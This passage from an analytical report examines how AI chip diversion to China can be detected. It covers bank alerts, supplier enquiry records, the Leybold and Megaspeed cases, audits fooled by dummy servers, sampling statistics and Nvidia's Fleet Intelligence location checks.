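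Financial records also tend to arrive late. A US bank generally has 30 days to report a suspicious payment after detecting it, and by then the servers may already be running. Century Litong's 2024 leasing deals did not become news until November 2026. Information that late may still help to count chips or prosecute someone, but it can't stop a shipment.

False alarms may be the hardest problem to fix. Suppose a bank handles a million payments for electronics, 100 of them for diverted AI chips, and its software flags 90% of those 100 and 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 payments for diverted chips and about 10,000 others. These numbers are invented, and probably overstate the software's accuracy.

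| Payments | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For diverted chips | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| For ordinary trade | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

About one in 112 alerts is real (90 of 10,089). A compliance officer who investigates them will spend nearly all their time on innocent customers, and may well start clearing alerts without much thought.

A second, independent check could remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the bank could compare each flagged payment with customs data, and that this confirmed 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. That would leave 72 real cases and about 100 false ones. Investigators could work through that many files, but they would miss 28 of the 100 payments they were looking for. Few banks can run this check by themselves, because customs services and banks rarely have access to each other's records.

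A tip similarly reduces the number of payments to check. FATF describes a 2017 Canadian case in which police told the country's financial intelligence unit that they suspected an electronics company of shipping controlled circuits. The unit reviewed banks' reports on the company and found transfers whose country of origin did not match the sender's address. It gave its findings to the police, who learned of people they had not known about and opened a new investigation.

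## What manufacturers and distributors can report

Suppliers may notice a covert buyer before any bank or customs service does, because the buyer has to ask for a quotation first. If every supplier refuses, no payment or shipment follows, and the only record is the enquiry in the suppliers' sales files.

Completed sales also give suppliers information that rarely appears on an invoice. A buyer may want a specification that doesn't suit the stated use, or turn down installation and support that most customers would pay for. If someone later requests a repair, the manufacturer learns that the machine is still in use and can use the serial number to find the original order. This information helps investigators only if someone at the company notices it and is willing to report a customer.

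### Leybold's export office

The German company Leybold, a leading maker of vacuum pumps and furnaces, sold equipment to the uninspected nuclear programs of Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s, as Albright reports in *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (2002). After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors linked two Leybold electron beam welders to Iraq's centrifuge program. Iraq had used one for research near Baghdad but had not yet unpacked the other, which was meant for a centrifuge factory, because an embargo had held up missing components.

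Inspectors first thought the welders had special attachments for holding centrifuge rotors, which would mean Leybold's staff must have known what the welders were for. Leybold replied that the attachments were standard fixtures for cylindrical tubes. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) reports that IAEA officials called this explanation "plausible" after reviewing the company's evidence.

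The evidence is less favourable to Leybold on a foundry that Iraq wanted in the mid-1980s. The Iraqis told the company the foundry was for tungsten and never mentioned uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. But Albright says an Iraqi negotiator's trip report makes clear that Leybold officials knew it would make uranium metal for nuclear weapons. Iraq did not buy the foundry from Leybold. The company denied knowingly supplying any weapons program, and American and German investigations led to no successful prosecutions.

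Leybold brought in new management in October 1990, before the inspectors reached Iraq. Years of bad press had already cost it business in Japan and the United States. Germany also tightened its export controls in 1990 and 1992 and drastically increased the penalties, according to a German defence lawyer's talk published by the Institute for Science and International Security. Every exporter now had to name a senior executive who was personally accountable for illegal exports. At Leybold this was the chief executive, Horst Heidsieck.

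Leybold opened a central export control office in May 1991. Staff had to complete a form at each stage of a sale, from the first quotation to shipping. One form had 26 questions, including whether an intermediary was involved and whether the buyer wanted unusual labelling, offered unusually good terms or kept Leybold's staff out of parts of its plant. The shipping department could not release anything without the export office's signature, even to customers in Germany.

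By 1993 the office had examined about 3,500 cases and turned down many orders, but Albright does not say how many it refused or reported to the authorities. He relies mostly on Leybold's own officials and papers, which could not show how many covert buyers still got through.

The refusals are easier to check because some customers protested in writing. In March 1992 Leybold adopted a charter that committed it to refusing even lawful exports if it had reason to think they would help a nuclear weapons program. That year it refused to supply spare parts for about 100 vacuum pumps it had sold to Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center over two decades. Soreq's purchasing manager replied that nobody else sold compatible heating elements and that some pumps might "come to an abrupt and permanent end". Leybold learned from the reply that its pumps were still running and that the centre could not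 easily replace them, which its old sales records could not have shown.

Leybold also refused to start up a furnace that it had already delivered to an Indian nuclear fuel plant, and had to pay a substantial penalty. The new policies cost it tens of millions of Deutschmarks in lost business, though it expected to earn that back elsewhere. Its officials complained that governments gave them little help identifying suspicious buyers. They found that neither Germany nor the United States had a central database of front companies, and that much of the relevant information was classified.

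### Enquiries that never became sales

After Leybold refused an order from India, it received the same request from a trading company in Bangkok and later from a firm in Moscow. Leybold's export office recognised the request both times because it kept a database of earlier ones.

Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009), in *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement*, describe a similar pattern at a large, unnamed European vacuum manufacturer. On 14 October 2006 a trading company, which they suspected of buying for Pakistan's secret nuclear program, sent identical requests for vacuum pumps and repair kits to several of the manufacturer's sales agents in Europe. The same day it sent the German office a second list. Two days later a company in Dubai sent that list to the offices in Germany and Singapore. On 1 November the trading company sent it to the German office again.

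A sales agent who saw only one of these requests would have had little reason for concern, since many of the goods were not on any control list. The manufacturer's central export office connected the requests, told the agents not to sell, and notified the authorities.

The requests alone connected the Dubai company to the suspected Pakistani agent, without evidence of a shared director or bank transfer. They also suggested that the program already had pumps, since the buyer wanted repair kits. The export office suspected that the goods were for uranium enrichment, but the requests could not establish this. Adding up the requests would also have greatly overstated demand, because the two companies repeated just two shopping lists across at least eight messages.

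Albright and colleagues put illicit enquiries at less than 0.1% of all those the manufacturer received. Its export office therefore looked at who was asking, how often and at which offices, as well as at the goods requested.

### The IAEA asks companies for help

*Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009) reports that before Libya gave up its program, the IAEA had noticed weak signs of undeclared activity there but did not know whether they were important. In November 2004 the agency set up a Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit, which Tarvainen headed. The unit brought together what the agency knew about procurement networks, so that an inspector working on one country could learn what the same traders had done in another.

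In 2006 the IAEA began an outreach program to learn from governments and companies about refused exports and unfulfilled enquiries. By the end of 2007 it had approached about 20 states, and several later provided information. Tarvainen does not say how many companies took part or how many reports they made. The "20 companies" that an IAEA spokesman mentioned to AFP in a 2004 report carried by Dawn were firms implicated in supplying the black market.

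Analysts can compare these reports with what a state has declared. According to the IAEA, they check whether quantities, dates, suppliers and recipients are consistent, and the agency may then question the state. An unfilled order for centrifuge parts may give inspectors a reason to ask questions, even though it does not prove that the state has centrifuges.

The scheme stayed voluntary because the IAEA's members would not agree even to a formal request for this information. A state that has adopted the IAEA's additional protocol must declare exports of certain equipment, but not enquiries that suppliers refused. The agency's staff proposed that its board ask all member states to voluntarily share procurement enquiries, export denials and information from suppliers. The committee considering the idea could not adopt any recommendations, so the agency had to make separate arrangements with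 willing states, under resolutions that only invited cooperation. It also did not regularly receive the notices of refused exports that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sent each other.

The IAEA promised participants a high degree of confidentiality, and companies had good reason to want it. After the Gulf War, inspectors published the names of firms whose equipment they found in Iraq, even when that equipment had not been under export controls. A participant interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from a US national laboratory, recalls that this was "very controversial". A company that expects to be named publicly may delete a suspicious email rather than report it.

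### Where chip sellers lose sight of the user

Nvidia rarely delivers a chip directly to the organisation that will use it. The table shows a typical chain, though some sales skip a level and others add several resellers.

| Level | What it can know | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | How many chips each server maker bought, their serial numbers, the stated end user of some large orders | Whether that statement is true |
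| Server maker | Serial numbers of complete machines, the first buyer, requests for installation and repair | Where the machine goes if the buyer resells it |
| Distributor or reseller | The buyer's contacts, delivery address and payment | Who owns the buyer, and who ends up with the goods |
| Cloud company | Its customers' accounts, payments and use of the chips | Who is behind a customer |

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His description fits many cases, but tracing may fail much earlier, when the first buyer names a false end user. Hsu lied to Lenovo about the end user, and Singapore prosecutors allege that Aperia executives did the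 same to Dell, Super Micro and Asus.

The vacuum manufacturer could compare suspicious requests because they all reached its own sales agents. Dell, Super Micro and Asus are competitors, so each would have seen only its own orders from Aperia. Nvidia supplies all three and is better placed to compare the orders, but only if the three companies tell it who their customers are. They have a commercial reason to withhold this, because Nvidia also sells complete systems.

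Even an honest customer may look suspicious for a while. According to The Korea Times, Huang said that servers often stay in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. During that time, a customer who requests no repairs or technical support may just be waiting for electricity.

### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had been installed at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026) reports that these were loan papers, and that a Shanghai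 company had pledged the rack as collateral for 96 million yuan ($14 million).

Three days later, Gigabyte announced that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company said the rack was never supposed to reach China, and it could not explain the move.

The match is strong evidence because the two records came from parties with different interests. A borrower in Shanghai wanted to identify its collateral, while Gigabyte, the manufacturer in Taiwan, had recorded a sale to Malaysia. Together, the records establish that the equipment in the loan papers was real, that Gigabyte made it and that its first buyer was in Malaysia.

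The numbers are slightly weaker evidence that the rack was in Shanghai. They came from paperwork, and a dishonest borrower could copy them from a photograph of a machine it did not have. That seems unlikely here, but someone would have to read the label in the data centre to rule it out. The $14 million loan also seems large for one rack, since Aivres sold Indosat racks with the same number of Blackwell chips for about $3 million each. This was a newer model and smuggled equipment costs more, but the lender may have had other collateral, or the borrower may have exaggerated the rack's value.

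The serial numbers do not show who moved the rack from Malaysia to China. The customer might have been a front company or have resold the rack in good faith to someone who lied. Gigabyte has not named the customer. According to Newsbricks, it said the customer was not one of the seven companies, including Megaspeed, that the US had just blacklisted. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack. Gigabyte declined to say whether it had ever sold to Megaspeed, but trade records Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers including Gigabyte's server unit.

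Gigabyte relied mostly on paperwork to prevent diversion. It required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. Newsbricks adds that the rack was a sample unit, that the contract banned resale and that Gigabyte had all the necessary export licences. Having those licences may be weak evidence of caution, because sales to Malaysia generally needed no US licence at the time. Gigabyte believed it had made further small shipments to the same customer after sending the rack. It threatened to stop shipping if the customer had broken the agreement, and it now plans to look more closely at who owns its buyers.

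Gigabyte found the customer within three days of learning about the Shanghai papers. It had held the sales record for about a year, but a manufacturer cannot tell from its own files which machines have been diverted. Someone first has to supply an identifying number from where the machine ended up. Gigabyte said neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it, so in this case the number came from journalists.

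### Nvidia's denials

A manufacturer earns as much from a diverted server as from any other, but if it discovers the diversion, it may lose a customer, face a government investigation and alarm investors. Gigabyte's shares fell by nearly 6% on the morning it announced the trace, though Newsbricks reports that they recovered most of the loss by the close. To discourage companies from ignoring signs of diversion, US export rules treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but prosecutors still have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate.

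Nvidia's public statements were a poor guide to how much smuggling there was. On 17 May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Three months earlier, Singapore prosecutors had charged three men over server sales, including executives at an Nvidia customer, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling*. The charges were unproven and Singapore did not know where the servers had ended up, so Huang could fairly have said that nobody had proved diversion, but not that there was no evidence of it.

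In October 2025, Hsu then pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. A year later, an Nvidia spokesperson was still saying that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion".

Huang conceded more when Congress questioned him. In nearly 12 hours behind closed doors on 1 December 2026, he acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's, according to Representative Gregory Meeks (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee said he would not say whether he stood by his earlier denials. On 3 December, he told the Senate Banking Committee that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China.

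Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with US export laws and had not knowingly diverted chips. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, though it had stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some inspections. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) quotes his opening statement, in which he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert chips". This claim covers only what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if many of its customers were diverting chips.

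Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US-China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that he found Huang careful rather than disingenuous. He said a customer could have diverted chips even if Nvidia did everything it could to track them. If he is right, Nvidia's tests could have missed diversion, so its earlier assurance that it had "repeatedly tested and sampled" data centres and found none is weak evidence that none occurred.

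A company's compliance staff cannot account for a conflict of interest that nobody has told them about.

Nvidia has created a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. It has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang says will help detect smuggling. Before these changes, it was unclear who was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had described the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible, but Teter testified that he was not. At Leybold, the export office could stop any shipment, and the chief executive was personally responsible for violations. Nvidia's new compliance officer would need similar power over sales to do the same job.

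### Voluntary reports, legal duties and rewards

Voluntary reporting works best with companies that already want to help. Albright and Gray report that some suppliers in the nuclear trade tipped off their governments and took part in sting operations. They also describe the New Jersey company Consarc, which warned the US Commerce Department that Iraq might divert the company's furnaces to weapons work and still ran into trouble over the contract. A less scrupulous company has no reason to report anything, so the number of voluntary reports is a poor measure of the number of covert purchases.

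The Chip Security Act was one of several chip bills before Congress in December 2026. As introduced in 2025, it would require exporters to tell BIS when they obtain credible information that a chip has been diverted. This would have covered Gigabyte's discovery if the company was subject to the rule. But a reporting requirement may lead some companies to avoid learning about diversion, and others to report every slightly odd order, overwhelming BIS with false alarms.

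Sellers would find it harder to evade a duty to report routine facts, such as the serial numbers and buyer in every sale and the details of every large order refused, because they wouldn't have to decide whether anything was suspicious. BIS could compare orders across competing server makers, as the vacuum manufacturer did across its sales offices, and look up serial numbers directly. Companies would object, with some justification, to giving a government their customer lists. The records would also stop at the first reseller unless the duty applied to later sales, many of which take place abroad.

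Whistleblower rewards encourage insiders to report directly to the government instead of through their company. Another American bill from 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. On a $10 million fine, that would be $1 million to $3 million, enough to tempt a warehouse manager or a salesperson. Reports from other insiders matter most when the person who should file the report is part of the scheme, as Taiwanese prosecutors allege of the Nvidia manager in the Keelung case.

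Tips have already started major cases, including the Singapore investigation and the search of the New Jersey warehouse. Financial rewards would probably bring in more tips, but also false accusations from business rivals and dismissed employees. Informants might also delay reporting so that the violation, and the likely fine, would grow. Front companies often cannot pay a fine, in which case there may be no reward, and a technician in a Chinese data centre would risk prison by reporting.

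Investigators can test some tips quickly by asking the informant for a serial number. An informant with access to the machines can often read one off a label, and the manufacturer can check it against its sales records.

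## Checking whether the goods are where the buyer says

A serial number can show that one machine is in the wrong place. To find out whether a buyer still has everything it imported, inspectors need to count its machines and compare the count with records of what came in and what went out. Accountants call this a reconciliation. For AI chips, it is a subtraction:

*chips unaccounted for = chips imported − chips lawfully moved on − chips counted on site*

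Chips count as "lawfully moved on" if the buyer resold them with the right papers, returned them for repair or scrapped them. Suppose customs records show that a cloud company in Malaysia imported 10,000 chips. It has papers for 1,500 that it sold to a data centre in Thailand, and inspectors count 7,800 at its own sites. That leaves 700 unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, and call the result "material unaccounted for".

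The 700 chips may be in China, but there are also duller explanations.

| Explanation | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | The company sent the chips to China without a licence | A serial number read off a machine there |
| Storage | The chips are in a warehouse that the inspectors did not visit | A visit to the warehouse |
| Delay | The chips cleared customs just before the count and had not reached the site | Delivery notes and a second count |
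| Bad data | A customs agent entered the same shipment twice | The supplier's invoices |

Bad data can produce very large gaps, because a "unit" on a customs form may be a single chip, a server with eight chips or a rack with 72. If an agent enters 100 racks as 100 units, the import total will be 7,100 chips too low.

Errors can also hide a gap. If the Malaysian company bought 700 chips from a local reseller, inspectors would count them even though they were not among its imports. The calculation would then show no gap even if 700 imported chips had left the country. Inspectors can avoid this by matching serial numbers instead of totals, which also identifies the missing machines. But they need the serial numbers of everything the company imported, and customs records rarely include them.

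### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

The largest public test of this method involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded by Alice Huang. It rents out AI computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers have included Alibaba. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that used customs data from both countries. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 units, more than half of them Blackwell chips. The units are probably individual chips, because the average price of about $34,000 is reasonable for one chip and its share of a server.

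Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. A year later its total assets had risen roughly 90-fold to almost $3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025; company conducts internal probe* (2026). That is consistent with the company owning a lot of hardware, but a balance sheet does not show where the hardware is.

Investigators can estimate how many chips a data centre could be running from its power supply, without getting inside. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, and Blackwell chips need more than that. US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. This suggests that some of the chips were not running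 at those sites and could have been in storage, at undisclosed sites, or in China. Thairath reports that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and that all the chips were accounted for. A later Bloomberg investigation gives reasons to doubt that those inspections were complete. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the investigation in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* and notes that her outlet has not verified the findings. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had found everything where it should be. The next month it said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but did not say how many chips were there. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they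 had no Megaspeed hardware.

The discrepancy involving the two operators may have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed could have moved its machines out since the visit, or another tenant could have held the lease. Nvidia declined to comment. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, so the company may have had to move many of its machines, and any earlier count may be out of date.

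Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had undercounted by 50,000 when it told US officials how many chips it had sold to Megaspeed through server makers. The count covered sales, not machines on site, so the error does not mean that 50,000 chips were missing from the data centres. But it could undermine Nvidia's assurance, because an inspector whose list omits 50,000 chips can find every chip on the list and honestly report that all are accounted for. Stanciuc does not say whether Nvidia's inspectors relied on the incomplete count.

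A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not say how many chips the company had sold to Megaspeed either, according to a summary of his closed-door interview by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (Gioino, 2026, *Troubling and potentially telling*). He also reportedly did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to it. A chief executive may not remember such figures, but Nvidia cannot say that all the chips are there unless someone at the company knows how many it sold.

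Megaspeed's contracts are not a reliable measure of how much equipment it has. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) describes internal documents, examined by Reuters, that record $13.3 billion of contracts involving Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025, almost three times the value of the known imports. But companies sometimes cancel orders after signing contracts, and the same server may appear in both a purchase contract and a rental contract. The documents do not show that any equipment reached China.

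### Imports after the cut-off

Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025, "prohibiting any further sales or shipments", Gioino reports. Yet Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia in November 2025, according to trade records that Stanciuc cites. The $4.6 billion total also runs to November 2025, so it may already include these chips.

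Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that since the ban the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. Such parts are unlikely to explain the November imports, because 17,544 chips would fill more than 240 racks. More plausibly, a server maker had bought the chips from Nvidia before June and delivered them later, or Megaspeed bought them from a reseller that Nvidia's ban did not cover. Either way, the hardware arrived despite the ban, though the imports may have been legal, since advanced chips could generally go to Malaysia without a US licence at the time.

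Nvidia's accounts of why it cut off Megaspeed differ. Stanciuc cites a person familiar with a call in the summer of 2026 in which Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity around Alice Huang. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some inspections. Both could be true, but the second matters more for the count because, if Megaspeed kept inspectors out of some sites, Nvidia could not have confirmed what was in them.

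### What the authorities have established

The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of the US investigation on 17 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and Commerce agents made an on-site end-use check with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation but has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

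Press accounts of the timeline do not report how many chips the agents saw in June 2025, or at which sites. Those details would be the best available check on what Nvidia said that winter.

Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Officers questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport. According to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that there was not enough evidence that she had committed a crime, although they suspected her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that investigations into the company itself were continuing.

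Malaysia has disclosed much less, although most of the company's data centres are there. Thairath reported in December 2025 that officials said they were continuously monitoring compliance but would not describe the scope of any investigation.

The rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026 cites a "significant risk" that they are or may become involved in diversion. It does not state that any of them has diverted chips, so the listing is evidence of officials' suspicions but does not add to the count. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

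Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on export controls, argues that the listing will hardly affect Megaspeed's access to chips. His reason is that TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and the listing lacks a designation that would extend it to goods made abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a separate US rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. If so, Megaspeed needs a licence for those chips, and BIS will now presume that it should refuse one.

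Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It says that it complies with US export controls and has cooperated with BIS inspections, and that media reports about it contain claims "not supported by verifiable evidence". It has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

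A census of the chips could settle much of the dispute. Megaspeed is paying for it, so outsiders would have good reason to distrust a bare total, but the lawyers could give BIS the serial number and location of every chip. BIS could then compare that list with Nvidia's and the server makers' records and visit some of the sites to see whether the machines were there.

### The 2,107 servers

Any of these checks can fail if inspectors count fake machines. US prosecutors allege that this happened with servers made by Super Micro.

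In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president of Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to an Associated Press report on the indictment, carried by WTOP, Liaw and Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went on to China.

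In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an audit. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that the team had seen non-working dummies and that the real equipment had already gone to China. The article does not give the number of dummies among the 2,107.

Even if every server had been real, the audit would not have covered the whole order. At about $300,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy more than 8,000 servers. That price is approximate, and some orders may not have been filled yet, but an auditor would still have needed to know where the rest of the servers were.

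The indictment also raises doubts about one auditor's independence, alleging that the auditor was away and staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that some of those involved prepared to deceive Commerce Department inspectors in December 2025. If so, the buyer expected to pass a government check as well as a company one.

The third defendant, Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty to four counts under a plea agreement dated 12 November 2026. He must give prosecutors information and testimony on request, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027. His plea does not prove the allegations against the other two men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

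Super Micro said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators. Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". The arrests partly support that claim, but if the allegations are true, the August audit does not.

Super Micro had reason to be wary well before the audit. In December 2024, Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia* reported, citing The Information, that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to randomly check customers in Southeast Asia after the Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its products were reaching China. People involved in smuggling had told The Information that they tried to evade Super Micro's recent inspections. The later audit could therefore have tested whether the servers were genuine, as well as counting them.

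### Authenticating a server

Auditors can confirm that a server is the machine in the maker's records by switching it on and testing its chips. The strongest test uses cryptography. A modern AI chip can hold a secret key, installed by its manufacturer, that nobody should be able to copy. The auditor's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Using a new number each time prevents the host from replaying an old answer, and a non-working dummy cannot answer at all.

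The test also identifies the individual chip, so auditors can check it against the serial numbers on the original order. They would catch a host that filled an empty space with fakes or with real chips from somewhere else.

However, the test requires power. Some servers may still be in their boxes, and a data centre may not have enough electricity to run them all. An auditor would have to choose some of the boxes and have the servers inside plugged in. This takes much longer than a visual inspection, so an auditor at a large site could test only a sample.

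### How many servers to test

Suppose a data centre declares 2,000 servers, but 100 of them are dummies. An auditor chooses 60 at random and authenticates each one. The first has a 95% chance of being genuine. The chance that all 60 are genuine is about 4.4%, slightly less than 0.95^60 (4.6%) because the auditor never picks the same server twice. The auditor therefore has about a 96% chance of finding at least one dummy by testing 3% of the servers.

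The size of the site makes little difference if the share of fakes stays the same. The same 60 tests would give about a 95% chance of finding a dummy among 20,000 servers if 1,000 were fake. But smaller diversions are harder to find. With only 20 dummies among the 2,000 servers, the chance falls to about 46%, and the auditor would need to test about 280 servers to bring it back to 95%. Twenty servers would hold 160 chips, which might not matter much for a national limit but would still matter to a prosecutor in a smuggling case.

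These figures assume that the auditor recognises every dummy tested. If a test detected a dummy only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 dummies in 60 tests would fall to about 78%. If the test could not distinguish a dummy from a real server, the auditor could check all 2,000 and find nothing wrong, which allegedly happened in August 2025.

The host must not choose the sample, either. It should first declare the location of every server, and the auditor should then draw the sample and test it as soon as possible. If the company has several sites, the auditor should draw from all of them, including warehouses.

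Even a perfect sample covers only the machines on the list. It would miss any servers the owner left off, so it would not have corrected a sales count that was 50,000 chips short. To detect such omissions, inspectors need import records or sales data from the suppliers.

As of 2024, BIS had a single export control officer responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. If each authentication takes ten minutes, that officer could test a sample of 60 servers in ten hours, but testing 2,000 would take more than eight 40-hour weeks. Sampling therefore lets a small staff cover many more sites. More officers would still help, because they could make repeat visits with little notice and investigate missing machines promptly.

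Inspectors would still need permission to enter, because BIS has no power to search a building in Malaysia or Singapore. That is one reason its agents went to Megaspeed with local police. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can refuse a licence for sales to a buyer that blocks inspections. This gives it more leverage over companies that want to keep buying, but a company that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose.

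### Chips that report their location

An inspection shows where the chips were on one day. Software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could check their location more often. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies, such as Megaspeed, that specialise in renting out AI chips.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a Fleet Intelligence customer installs an open-source program on its servers that collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and with Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the two newer generations, it also includes cryptographic proof that the components are authentic. A buyer's H100s would therefore get a weaker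 check, even though they are still worth smuggling.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location partly from how long messages take to travel. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a message from a computer in Kuala Lumpur makes the round trip to a chip in two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because that round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds.

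A slow reply is much less informative, because a reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from a data centre in Malaysia with a congested connection. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a trusted computer, but cannot prove that the chip has been moved away. It also needs trusted computers near every data centre, and the chip has to sign its reply so that another machine cannot reply in its place. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during an audit.

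Limited coverage is another weakness. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia has not said how many chips the requirement should cover, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it covers now. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson referring to "tens of millions of GPUs" in service in approved countries. By that count the tool covers less than 1%, though the spokesperson may have included chips much less powerful than an H100.

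The new requirement will raise the share, but it applies only to neoclouds. It does not cover a trading company that buys servers to resell and may never switch them on. Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply. The obvious penalty would be to refuse them more chips.

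A smuggler will not install the program, but a missing report can still be useful. If Nvidia knows from its sales records that a customer has 5,000 chips and only 4,000 are reporting, inspectors know which 1,000 to ask about. Many will be broken, switched off or still in boxes, and the customer can show these to an inspector, who can authenticate them on the spot. This would continuously check reports against sales, provided that Nvidia has a complete list of the chips it sold.

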